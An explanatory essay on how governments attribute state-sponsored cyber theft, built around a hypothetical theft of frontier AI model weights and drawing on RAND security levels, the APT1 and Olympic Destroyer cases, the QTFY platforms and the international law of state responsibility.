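# Attributing State Cyber Theft Before Retaliating, and the Case of Stolen AI Models

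## What attribution means and why a stolen AI model raises the question

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion into a computer network and who is responsible for it. When secrets are stolen over a network, governments have to make that judgement about people who work from far away, route their traffic through other people's machines and deny involvement afterwards. A government that wants to punish the theft must first decide who is responsible, and its allies, courts and public may ask how it knows. In the familiar cases the thief takes documents, designs or correspondence, but AI companies also hold trained models, which are a different kind of target. If a foreign state copied one, the victim would still have to prove who did it, and would have less time to do so.

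Suppose an American AI company finds, in a data centre's traffic records, that several terabytes of data left over a few weeks in small encrypted pieces. Together, the pieces make up the weights of its best model, which it has not released. The company calls the FBI. Some of the servers that received the data were used in earlier espionage that analysts tie to a foreign intelligence service. But a contractor with access to the same data centre resigned last month, and a criminal gang has been boasting on a forum about breaking into AI companies. Officials in Washington have to decide whether to raise the theft with the foreign government, whether to do so publicly, and whether to retaliate.

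Attribution is those officials' belief about who was responsible, and it may identify only a machine or a group of operators, or it may identify a government. Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named actor or state was responsible. A government can be quite sure who was responsible and not say so, perhaps to protect an informant. Retaliation is any measure by which the victim penalizes the state it holds responsible. It need not be announced, so a covert operation that wrecks the thief's servers also counts.

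A government's possible responses range from a private protest by its ambassador to military force. Between these, it can openly accuse the other state, alone or with allies, or expel some of its diplomats. It can indict individual officers, who will probably never stand trial, and impose sanctions on people and companies. It can also take a countermeasure, which is an act that international law would normally forbid but permits in answer to another state's unlawful act. Some useful responses don't involve punishment, such as counterintelligence. *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar* (Hodgson, Shokh and Balk, 2022), a study for the American research organisation RAND, recommended using it more, particularly deception, so that a spying state gains less from what it takes. The study also found some promise in governments calling out bad behaviour together. It was prompted by the SolarWinds compromise,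 a foreign espionage campaign against American agencies and companies that came to light in December 2020. Policymakers called for a response at the time but, as RAND noted, had little idea what might be effective or appropriate against espionage.

Most punitive options depend on knowing who committed the theft. RAND's *Can the United States Deter Threats from Uncertain Origins?* finds that threats of punishment, appeals to taboo and attempts to rally international condemnation are largely ineffective when nobody is certain who is acting. Defence is likely to work best in such cases. It does little for a company whose weights have already been stolen, though it may protect the next model.

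### What the thief gets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024) singled them out as the part of an AI system most worth guarding because they are the product of everything that went into training. To reproduce them without stealing them, a rival needs the computing power, the data and the algorithmic improvements. For 2023 models, RAND cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structural plan of the network) and enough computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The thief can also run the model without restrictions, because the owner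 cannot monitor how the stolen copy is used.

Stolen documents are rarely as ready to use as stolen model weights. Plans for a jet engine give a rival a head start, but the rival still needs alloys, factories and years of testing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction within AI, between weights and the techniques and know-how used to build models. Stolen weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research, while a stolen training recipe helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

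But they add that some know-how may be worth more than any single model, because a good technique improves every model its holder trains afterwards. Stolen weights give the thief only one model, which becomes outdated as the owner trains successors, although the weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. The loss of weights is therefore most serious early on, when investigators know least.

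No one can take back stolen weights. That is true of any digital file, but a stolen memo only describes something, while a complete copy of the weights is the working model. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Those were leaks rather than operations by a foreign service, but no sanction or indictment would have recovered the files. Retaliation cannot undo the theft of a model, but it can discourage the next theft or make this one less profitable.

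This also weakens one of the few reassuring points in RAND's work on threats of uncertain origin. RAND suggested that states that want to stay hidden probably have to limit the scale of what they do. That limit may constrain a campaign against hundreds of networks, but it may not hinder a thief who wants one file.

How much the loss matters depends on what the model can do. The stakes rose visibly on 2 December 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that an adversary that obtained the same discoveries, by theft or by its own research, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. The NSA believes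 that adversaries are already storing encrypted material to read later.

A developer can also copy a model without stealing a file, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation. The copier sends many questions to the target model through the ordinary customer interface, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model has some of the original's abilities but different weights, and the copier needs its own chips and engineers to train it. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the technique is not suspicious in itself. Whether distillation is an offence depends on whose model supplied the answers and on what terms. RAND nevertheless lists it among the ways an attacker can target a model.

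Stealing a model's weights and distilling the model differ greatly for attribution. A thief who takes weights has to get past the company's defences, and investigators can look for traces of the break-in, whereas someone who distils a model may look like a customer who uses it unusually heavily. The public accusations of 2026 closest to the hypothetical theft concern distillation. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic claims that seven labs based in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have carried out distillation attacks since February. This is a company's accusation against other companies, and it concerns a model's answers rather than its weights.

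### How well the labs guard their weights

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. The study draws on interviews with 32 experts, some from government and some from AI companies. It lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including hacking, bribery, planted employees and armed break-ins.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of what it takes |
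|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that hinders copying |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
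| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought level 3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

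On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones. The reviews put both companies at or just below level 3, a rating also reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has closely examined both companies' security, told the paper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that, according to Rosen, the companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and give fewer employees access to sensitive material, all of which could slow their research.

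The rating comes from two unnamed people, and Anthropic disputes it, saying RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact number but a weaker one to the main finding, which Anthropic had already conceded in August. Faisal notes that, in a risk report that month, the company said its safeguards could not handle sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer's safeguards could.

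Smaller incidents point the same way. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route was open for several weeks but that nobody took model weights. In September, news broke that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They did so within a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Neither incident was the work of a state, which shows that others can also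 get into AI companies' systems.

Weak security makes theft easier and attribution harder. If weights were stolen from a system that met level 5, investigators could start with a very short list of suspects, since few organisations could have done it. At a company at or below level 3, the list would be longer, because the thief could be a foreign intelligence service, a contractor or a criminal gang.

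A company may also fail to notice a theft, so the one in the hypothetical was fairly lucky to find the missing terabytes. The Washington Times (2024) carried an anecdote from Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI about a lab security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared in public. But a state that wanted a model for intelligence work would have no reason to enter it in a public ranking. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Harris and co-authors also warned, in work covered by TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that even the most advanced data centres then under construction were probably open to model theft, and that some sites might be impossible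 to refit.

### From the alarm to an answer

The company's investigators first gather what the intruders left on its machines, compare it with earlier cases and try to recognise a group. Recognising the group is not enough to attribute the theft to a government, because the operators might be officers of a state, contractors in its pay, or criminals whom it tolerates. Analysts then have to state how sure they are, in words that a minister cannot easily misread.

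After that, officials decide how much to publish, knowing that each detail may help the thief avoid detection next time. Before deciding whether to act, they judge whether the evidence is strong enough for the response they have in mind. A private protest requires less evidence than sanctions, and far less than force.

The order is likely to be messier in a crisis. An official who already favours sanctions will ask the analysts for the kind of evidence sanctions require, and the need to protect a valuable informant can rule out an indictment before anyone drafts one.

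## Tracing an intrusion to a group of operators

The investigators in the hypothetical theft start with a few server addresses and an unusual amount of outgoing traffic. From there they have to work towards identifying a government, and they become less certain as they go. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide this work into three levels, which they call the Q Model. At the tactical level, technicians ask how the intruders got in and what they did. At the operational level, analysts combine the technical findings with other information and ask what kind of operation this was and what sort of attacker could have run it. At the strategic level, senior officials ask who was responsible and why.

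A log file can establish how someone entered a network, but it rarely shows why. Rid and Buchanan therefore expect uncertainty to grow as investigators move from technical evidence to questions of motive, and more technical detail does not necessarily reduce it. Investigators do not always start with technical evidence, since an intelligence agency may hear of an operation from an informant before the victim notices anything.

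Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, distinguishes between attributing an intrusion to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. In his example, an attack on a Pentagon computer in San Francisco comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime gang, has taken over her machine from Greece. The head of the gang recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who mentioned having problems with the San Francisco facility. Investigators could trace every machine and identify George, and still not know whether to blame Greece, China, the gang or Russia.

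| Rid and Buchanan's level | What it asks | Nearest answer in Lin | In the theft of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | How did they get in, and what did they do? | The machine | Which servers received the weights, and whose login moved them |
| Operational | What kind of operation was it, and what sort of attacker ran it? | The human operator | Whether the tools and servers match earlier espionage |
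| Strategic | Who is responsible, and why? | The ultimately responsible party | Whether a government was behind it |

The middle row is only a loose match, because Lin's answer there is a person, while operational analysis usually yields a group. Investigators often recognise a group without knowing the name of anyone in it. Rid and Buchanan agree that the aim is to identify an organisation. But hackers don't openly show who they work for, so the best way to identify their employer is sometimes to trace one careless individual.

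How far to trace an intrusion depends on the purpose. A company that only wants to cut the thief off can stop at the machine. A prosecutor needs to identify George, and a government considering sanctions needs to identify the party behind him.

### What intruders leave behind

An investigation usually begins with an indicator of compromise, a trace such as a server address or a file's digital fingerprint. Investigators then collect logs and make disk images, which are exact copies of the affected drives. Logs can show which account signed in, from where, and which files it opened. A machine's memory may still hold the commands the intruders typed. Analysts can sometimes tell from these commands whether the intruders wanted something in particular or were just browsing.

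An intruder can easily delete a log. Altering one so that it looks untouched takes more work, and Rid and Buchanan describe tools for changing timestamps as much less common than simple precautions such as encrypting stolen data on its way out. The small encrypted pieces in the hypothetical therefore do little to identify who took them. Logs also expire. Lin points out that an internet provider may keep its record of which customer held an address only briefly, or may have put many customers behind one address. In either case, investigators may be unable to trace the address to a single customer.

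Analysts can compare more features in malware, the intruders' own software. Each file has a hash, a short value computed from its contents, and two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Changing a single character changes the hash, so an intruder can easily defeat that check. Analysts therefore also compare the code, because rewriting a program until it no longer resembles its author's earlier work takes programmers' time. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, credits code comparison with tying the WannaCry ransomware to the Lazarus Group, a set of hackers linked to North Korea.

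Linking intrusions by shared code works best when the code is rare. Researchers were reasonably sure that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared modules that were not widely available. But plenty of hacking software is public, and some suppliers give the same tools to several groups. Programs also contain traces of how they were built, such as the time they were compiled, folder names and the language setting of the programmer's computer. Anyone who knows about these traces can easily edit them.

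Intruders usually reach a victim through a chain of other people's computers, or through servers they rent or own. Reusing these machines saves money, but it also lets investigators link one operation to the next. Investigators may be able to trace a rented server to registration records, or a server the group owns to a physical location. Intruders can falsify registration details for free, but replacing hundreds of servers after every operation is expensive. To frame another group through reused servers, an intruder would have to get control of a server that the group had really used. In the hypothetical, the link to earlier espionage rests on reused servers, so its strength depends on whether anyone else could have been using them at the time.

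Working hours and language are weaker clues. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers in 2014, they noted that the officers' servers checked for instructions only during Shanghai business hours, with a break for lunch. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, suspected native Spanish speakers behind a spying program called Careto partly because of the slang in its code. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of clue fairly easy to fake. Setting a clock wrong or borrowing a swear word does take almost no effort, but keeping dozens of people on another country's office hours for several years would be much harder.

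The choice of target is harder to disguise, because the thief has to take what it came for. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, and stolen military plans suggest spies. One espionage program exposed in 2014 contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". An intruder can add decoy victims, but each extra break-in takes work and increases the chance of being caught. The theft of a frontier model is weaker evidence, since any of the suspects would want one. What else the intruders searched for might narrow the list more.

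Tracing an intrusion to its operators depends largely on their carelessness. Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once revealed his real IP address by forgetting to switch on an anonymising service before he joined a chat system that the FBI had compromised. Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing evidence in published cases came from mistakes like this, or from operators who had not thought about forensics. They take some comfort in how reliably adversaries make mistakes. But published cases would give that impression even if many intruders were careful, because intruders who are never found don't appear in them.

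### Grouping intrusions

Analysts next compare the new intrusion with old ones. According to Cisco Talos, the security research unit of the network company Cisco, they look at the malware, the indicators of compromise, the servers, the choice of victims, and the intruder's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), meaning its habitual ways of working. If enough of these match, the analysts assign the intrusions to one cluster, a set they judge to be the work of a single group.

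An appendix to *APT1* (2013), a report by Mandiant, an American firm that investigates break-ins, describes how tracing an intrusion to a group can go wrong. Two unrelated groups may break into the same computer. Groups share malware and sometimes staff, and a freelancer may work for several of them. Mandiant therefore weighs each trace by how likely it is to be unique. HTRAN, a free relay tool, does not identify the intruder on its own. A custom-made back door (a program that lets the intruder return) is much stronger evidence, though even that is generally not enough by itself.

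Security companies use different rules to sort intrusions into groups, so their groups don't always match. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) lists nine public names for one Russian military unit, including Sandworm, VoodooBear and Iron Viking.

Clustering also works only if there is an earlier intrusion to match. A group that spies on a hundred companies can't easily build new tools and rent new servers for each one. But a state that wanted a single file might think the expense worthwhile, and investigators would then have a detailed picture of the intruder but no earlier intrusion to compare it with.

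### APT1

In the main part of its report, Mandiant follows the traces left by one cluster of intrusions to a suspected military unit. The company had tracked the group, which it called APT1 (for "advanced persistent threat"), through nearly 150 victims over seven years. It saw the group take 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months, about as much as in the hypothetical theft.

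APT1 reached its victims through hijacked computers, some of which Mandiant was able to watch. Between January 2011 and January 2013, Mandiant confirmed 1,905 logins through Remote Desktop, a Microsoft program for controlling a computer remotely. Remote Desktop automatically sends the user's keyboard setting, which in 97% of the sessions was Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, of which 817 were Chinese, most of them in four blocks of Shanghai addresses. The group also used HTRAN. Using this tool doesn't identify a group, but the operator has to type in the address that should receive the victim's traffic. Of the 614 different addresses that operators typed in, 613 were in the same four blocks.

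Mandiant also traced individual operators. In January 2004, someone calling himself UglyGorilla used a Chinese military website to ask a professor whether China had "cyber troops". That October he registered the group's first known web domain, and in 2007 he signed a piece of malware with his nickname. A leaked user list from a hacking forum later showed that he had opened his account from one of the Shanghai address blocks. On another site he gave his name as Wang Dong. Mandiant watched a second operator, DOTA, sign up for a Google account and enter, within seconds, a code that Google had sent to a Shanghai mobile number. Others tried harder to hide, not always successfully. One registrant claimed to live in Ohio but gave a phone number with a Chinese prefix and misspelled the town's name in two separate registrations.

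This evidence places the group in Shanghai. To link it to the Chinese army, Mandiant compared it with Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, which had its headquarters in a district that two of the four address blocks appeared to serve. The unit recruited English speakers with advanced computing skills, and the state-owned China Telecom had supplied it with special fibre-optic lines. The one alternative Mandiant conceded was that a secret, well-funded organisation of mainland Chinese speakers was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates, but it considered this unlikely.

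China dismissed Mandiant's report as "groundless", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?*. The report's final step is the weakest, since it rests on resemblance and Mandiant produced no order from the army. The earlier steps are much harder to explain away, because an impostor would have had to imitate Shanghai operators for years, without a slip, on machines where there was little reason to expect anyone to be watching. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five members of Unit 61398, with Wang Dong named first on the indictment.

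Mandiant's case was strong because it had so much evidence. An AI company whose weights were stolen once would have far fewer logins to examine, and an attacker could much more easily leave a false trail in them.

### Olympic Destroyer

The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer laid such a trail. Their malware struck computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, the day of the opening ceremony. It wiped data, and the Games' website reportedly went down, so spectators could not print their tickets.

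Analysts soon found clues pointing to several suspects. Cisco Talos found that the malware erased only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as malware from a Lazarus offshoot did. Intezer, another security company, matched 18.5% of the code to a password-stealing tool used by a Chinese group, APT3. It also found a function for generating encryption keys that only APT10, a second Chinese group, had been known to use. The malware spread in a way that resembled NotPetya, a destructive program that Britain blamed on Russia that month. Most of these clues were weak. The code shared with APT3 came from Mimikatz, which anyone can download, and anyone could have copied the Lazarus routine from published descriptions.

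A better clue was the Rich header, an undocumented and rarely examined record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program, listing the tools and components used to build it. Kaspersky found that the header in the file-wiping component was identical to one in Lazarus malware. According to SecurityWeek, it appeared in no other files in the company's database. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* reports that the researchers tentatively concluded this was another Lazarus operation before they went back and checked the match, although the company's technical write-up says the match seemed too good to be true from the beginning.

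The header belonged to a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolkit from 1998. But the wiper referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and it began with instructions that only the 2010 version of the toolkit produces. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky also found another version of the wiper, apparently built less than two hours after the attack reached hotels in Pyeongchang. Its developers had removed an hour's delay before shutdown, presumably because they were in a hurry, and had left the genuine header in place.

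Exposing the fake did not reveal who had made it. Kaspersky still called the attribution an open question, and noted only that the attackers had used a private network service and a hosting company previously seen with Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. According to CyberScoop, The Washington Post cited American intelligence officials who blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The US and UK governments formally accused the GRU in October 2020. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment that accused two of the officers of writing parts of the malware, and the UK government said that the GRU had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Sofacy is not among the nine names that Britain gave for the unit responsible, so the hosting clue may have pointed to the wrong group, although it pointed to the right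 country.

### How rare are false flags?

A false flag is evidence planted to make an intrusion look like someone else's work, and several experts have said that states seldom use one. SC Magazine quotes Kevin Mandia, chief executive of the company that published the APT1 report, who called this restraint "one of the last rules of the playground" and argued that states hold back because they don't want everyone else doing it too. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, was asked on the same panel about successful false flags and said "I don't know of a big one", according to Vumetric's *False-flag cyberattacks a red line for nation-states, says Mandiant boss* (2022). James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, had earlier told The Cipher Brief that there were surprisingly few (reposted by Strategic Study India, 2018). He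 also thought a false flag could be as simple as copying known code or inserting a few words of another language.

Mandia's rule does not fit Russia if Britain was right about the GRU. Joyce's remark is harder to test, because a completely successful false flag would be recorded as someone else's attack, and the NSA would not know about it either. Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky, quoted by the Australian broadcaster SBS, said that hackers had used false flags before Olympic Destroyer, though he ranked this one among the most sophisticated known.

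The count of false flags also depends on the definition. The hackers who attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 left a message from the "Guardians of Peace", and the United States attributed the attack to North Korea. The Cipher Brief treats an invented persona like this as one kind of false flag. If such personas count, false flags are not especially rare.

Forged technical evidence that fools experts is probably rare, because the forger has to get every layer right, including those investigators haven't disclosed that they examine. A spy who expects to go unnoticed also has little reason to frame anyone. Someone stealing a frontier model might have more reason, since the victim could be expected to retaliate. The Cipher Brief warns that the retaliation would then hit whoever the attacker had impersonated. AI that can imitate a known group's habits would make such a forgery easier.

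### When the thief has a password

An engineer with permission to read a model's weights can sign in during office hours and copy them. This leaves investigators no malware to compare with older samples and no hijacked server to trace. If the engineer carries the copy out on a drive, there may be no suspicious network traffic either. Lin similarly notes that forensics directed at internet activity may reveal nothing useful about attacks that begin with a contaminated USB stick. The company might have an access log entry, a record that someone plugged in a device, and the times a badge opened a door. Those records could identify the engineer, but not who was paying the engineer.

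Even the engineer's guilt may be doubtful. In another of Lin's examples, a file disappears from an employee's computer, and network records show that the deletion came from his supervisor's machine. She denies deleting it. She may have forgotten, or be lying, or someone may have tricked her into doing it or used her login. The same confusion can arise when someone steals model weights using an employee's login. Investigators may not be able to tell whether the employee took the weights, sold the password, or had it stolen by a foreign intelligence service.

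Rid and Buchanan advise investigators never to rule out an insider at the outset, and to consider one more likely when the intrusion required proprietary knowledge that is hard to get. That seems to include knowing where a company keeps an unreleased model and how much data can leave before an alarm goes off. In the hypothetical, the contractor who resigned and the servers used in earlier espionage may both have been involved in the same theft. Investigators cannot tell from the logs whether the contractor sold a password to a foreign intelligence service or had it stolen, but they might be able to tell from bank records or an intercepted message.

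Moonlight Maze, one of the earliest big cases, was a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other bodies that came to light in 1998. American investigators had to supplement forensic data from the victims' computers with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead photographs of suspect buildings for signs of recently installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, this additional evidence made it possible to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

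## Linking the operators to a government

Identifying the group behind an intrusion does not establish whom the group was working for. Army officers, a ministry's contractors and freelancers could all live in the same city, keep the same hours and use the same kind of keyboard, so the traces that placed APT1 in Shanghai would barely distinguish them.

In a wanted notice, the Justice Department accuses two Chinese hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, of selling stolen data to various customers, only some of whom were connected to the Chinese government or military. Zhou allegedly sold data that Yin had stolen through i-Soon, a company whose main customers were Chinese ministries. An analyst who was certain that Yin had broken into a network would still not know whether anyone in the Chinese government had asked him to. An analyst who recognized i-Soon's tools could also wrongly attribute a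 ministry's intrusion to the company. According to the FBI (2025), i-Soon sold ministries hacking platforms as well as information, so ministry officers may have used its tools themselves.

### A scale of state involvement

In *Beyond Attribution*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, Healey (2012) criticized analysts for "attribution fixation", the belief that they could not judge which nation was behind an attack until forensics had identified the machines involved. He argued that "who is to blame?" can matter more to policymakers than "who did it?", and proposed a scale of ten kinds of state involvement. The right-hand column below shows where four common terms fall on that scale.

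| Healey's category | The state's part in the attack | Common term |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop it | |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but can't stop it | |
| State-ignored | Knows about it and does nothing | Awareness |
| State-encouraged | Encourages the attackers as a matter of policy | |
| State-shaped | Gives the attackers some support | Material assistance |
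| State-coordinated | Suggests details of the operation | |
| State-ordered | Tells outsiders to attack on its behalf | Direction |
| State-rogue-conducted | Its own forces attack without permission | Execution, but unauthorised |
| State-executed | Its own forces attack under its control | Execution |
| State-integrated | Its forces and outsiders attack together | Execution |

Accusing a government of awareness is a weak charge, because it may know about a theft from police who are watching the thieves or from thieves who have offered it the goods. A September 2026 accusation over copied AI models referred to "Chinese government awareness", and that phrase alone placed Beijing no further down the table than the third row. Material assistance means money, tools, servers or a safe place to work. Direction is more specific and requires that the state told the attackers to carry out the theft.

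The order of the categories is debatable near the bottom. A government that orders a theft through a contractor seems more to blame than one whose officers steal against orders, but Healey puts the rogue officers further along the scale. People also often use vaguer terms that cover most of the scale. The European research organisation interface, for example, defines "state-backed" operations as those from state-encouraged to state-integrated, which is seven of the ten categories.

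Healey also wanted to hold nations responsible for major attacks that start on their territory or that their citizens carry out. Victims would then not have to find a government's order, and governments might be pushed to police their own hackers. But the rule gives strange results in Lin's example of George, the Chinese citizen who works from Greece for a Russian gang. Greece and China would both be responsible for his attacks, while Russia, where the gang's leader had been dining with an intelligence officer, might not be. The rule also depends on investigators knowing where the attack started, which hackers try hard to hide.

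### What the law requires

To take countermeasures, a victim has to show that the theft was legally the other state's own act. Finlay and Payne's *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks* calls attribution critical because the law of state responsibility does not apply without it. The act must also break an international obligation, and states have never agreed that espionage in itself does so.

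The usual tests come from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but Canfil (2016) notes in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that many lawyers presume they roughly describe existing customary international law.

Article 4 makes a state responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army and intelligence services. Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, gives Unit 61398 as an example. If Mandiant identified APT1 correctly, China was responsible for the group's intrusions even without evidence of an order. The same applies to Russia and the GRU. A state is also responsible when its officers disobey orders. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, a legal exercise from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, a military hacking unit's conduct is attributed to the state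 even if the unit "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The law therefore treats Healey's rogue officers much like obedient ones, provided they were acting as officers and not stealing privately.

Article 5 covers people and companies that are not state organs but that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private firm that provides public security. A hacking contractor fits this category poorly, because a ministry can hire one through a confidential contract, and a victim would struggle to identify a law that gave the contractor public powers.

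Under Article 8, a state is responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 also makes it responsible for conduct that it did not order but later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The standard case is the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. Militants took the building, and the occupation became an act of the state when the Iranian government approved it and kept it going.

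The test for how much control Article 8 requires comes from a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that this did not make the contras' abuses American acts, even if the United States had also helped to choose targets and plan operations. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including arming the contras. It confirmed the effective control test in 2007, in a case about genocide in Bosnia. A looser test, "overall control", applies in armed conflict, but Chatham House points out that merely financing or equipping hackers would not meet that test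 either.

The effective control test fits contractors poorly because a client can get what it wants without controlling how they get it. Suppose a ministry pays a company a yearly fee for whatever it can obtain from American AI developers. The company picks the developer, finds a way in and decides when to copy the weights. The ministry receives a stolen frontier model, but it did less to direct the theft than the United States did to direct the contras. If the ministry instead names the developer and asks for the weights in the contract, it has given an instruction, and Article 8 applies. Legal attribution may therefore depend on the terms of a contract that the victim is unlikely to see.

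The contractor may also steal the weights before looking for a buyer. In that case the state gave no instruction, and a secret purchase is hardly an acknowledgement under Article 11, although some lawyers would accept approval or acquiescence as adoption. The state could also be responsible under Article 4, but according to Chatham House an outside group counts as a state organ only if it depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy. Whether a contractor qualifies depends on the terms of its contract, which are hard to prove.

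Such a strict rule has some justification, because a government that funds a group does not always know what the group will do next, and a victim may retaliate against the wrong party. But the rule favours governments that keep their distance from their proxies. Chatham House reports that critics describe the position of such proxies as a "normative safe zone", and says this is part of their appeal to Russia.

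### QScan and QTRouter

Investigators can learn a lot about a contractor without finding out who ordered a given intrusion, as an American case from 2026 shows. On 26 August the Justice Department (2026) and the FBI announced that they had seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms. They blamed a "state-sponsored" group called QTFY, employed by a private Chinese company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology.

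One platform, QScan, searched the internet for vulnerable machines and tried to break into them. According to an FBI agent's affidavit quoted in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026), QScan processed over two million tasks on a single day in 2024. The other, QTRouter, hid the operators by passing their traffic through rented servers, commercial services and hijacked household devices such as routers and cameras, so that an attack from China could appear to come from near its target.

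The Bureau, a Canadian news site, describes in detail how the affidavit connects the platforms to the company. In August 2019 someone tried twice to enter a NASA server through a flaw NASA had already patched. The internet address behind the attempts led to an account in the name of a man in Changsha, linked to two Gmail addresses. Search warrants to Google then revealed five connected accounts. Shared recovery addresses and tracking cookies showed that the same user was accessing some of them. The accounts contained years of complaints from organisations under attack, including an Ohio medical centre.

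Payment and registration records provided more evidence because the operators, as in the APT1 case, had hidden them less well than their attacks. In February 2022 a QTFY account paid $85.70 through PayPal to register one of the three domains that the FBI later seized. The payment was made with a Chinese bank's debit card from an internet address in Jiangsu, the province whose capital is Nanjing. Whoever registered the second domain used an address in Taiwan, but the payment and subscriber records showed a Chinese bank card, phone number and name.

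This evidence makes it hard to doubt that QTFY ran the platforms. The evidence about its clients is thinner, or at least less of it is public. According to The Bureau, the affidavit cites payments from the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, as an indication that the company hacked on Beijing's behalf. A technical advisory from the FBI, the NSA and the CNMF, an American military cyber force, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), lists nine organisations that had business relationships with the company as of June 2026. Two are ministry units, one of which had signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. But the list also includes an environmental construction office in Hunan province, so a business relationship does not by itself mean hacking.

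The link to the army is weaker still. The Washington Times (2026) reports that court documents name the People's Liberation Army as a customer, and QTFY's staff included former soldiers who used their contacts to win contracts. But none of the nine organisations on the list is an army unit, though two had bid for projects at an army-run university.

The most telling evidence in the advisory is technical identifiers in login traffic from Chinese addresses, which indicate that government personnel in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan used QTRouter themselves. If one of them used it to break into an American network, Article 4 would apply directly, and the company would only have supplied the equipment.

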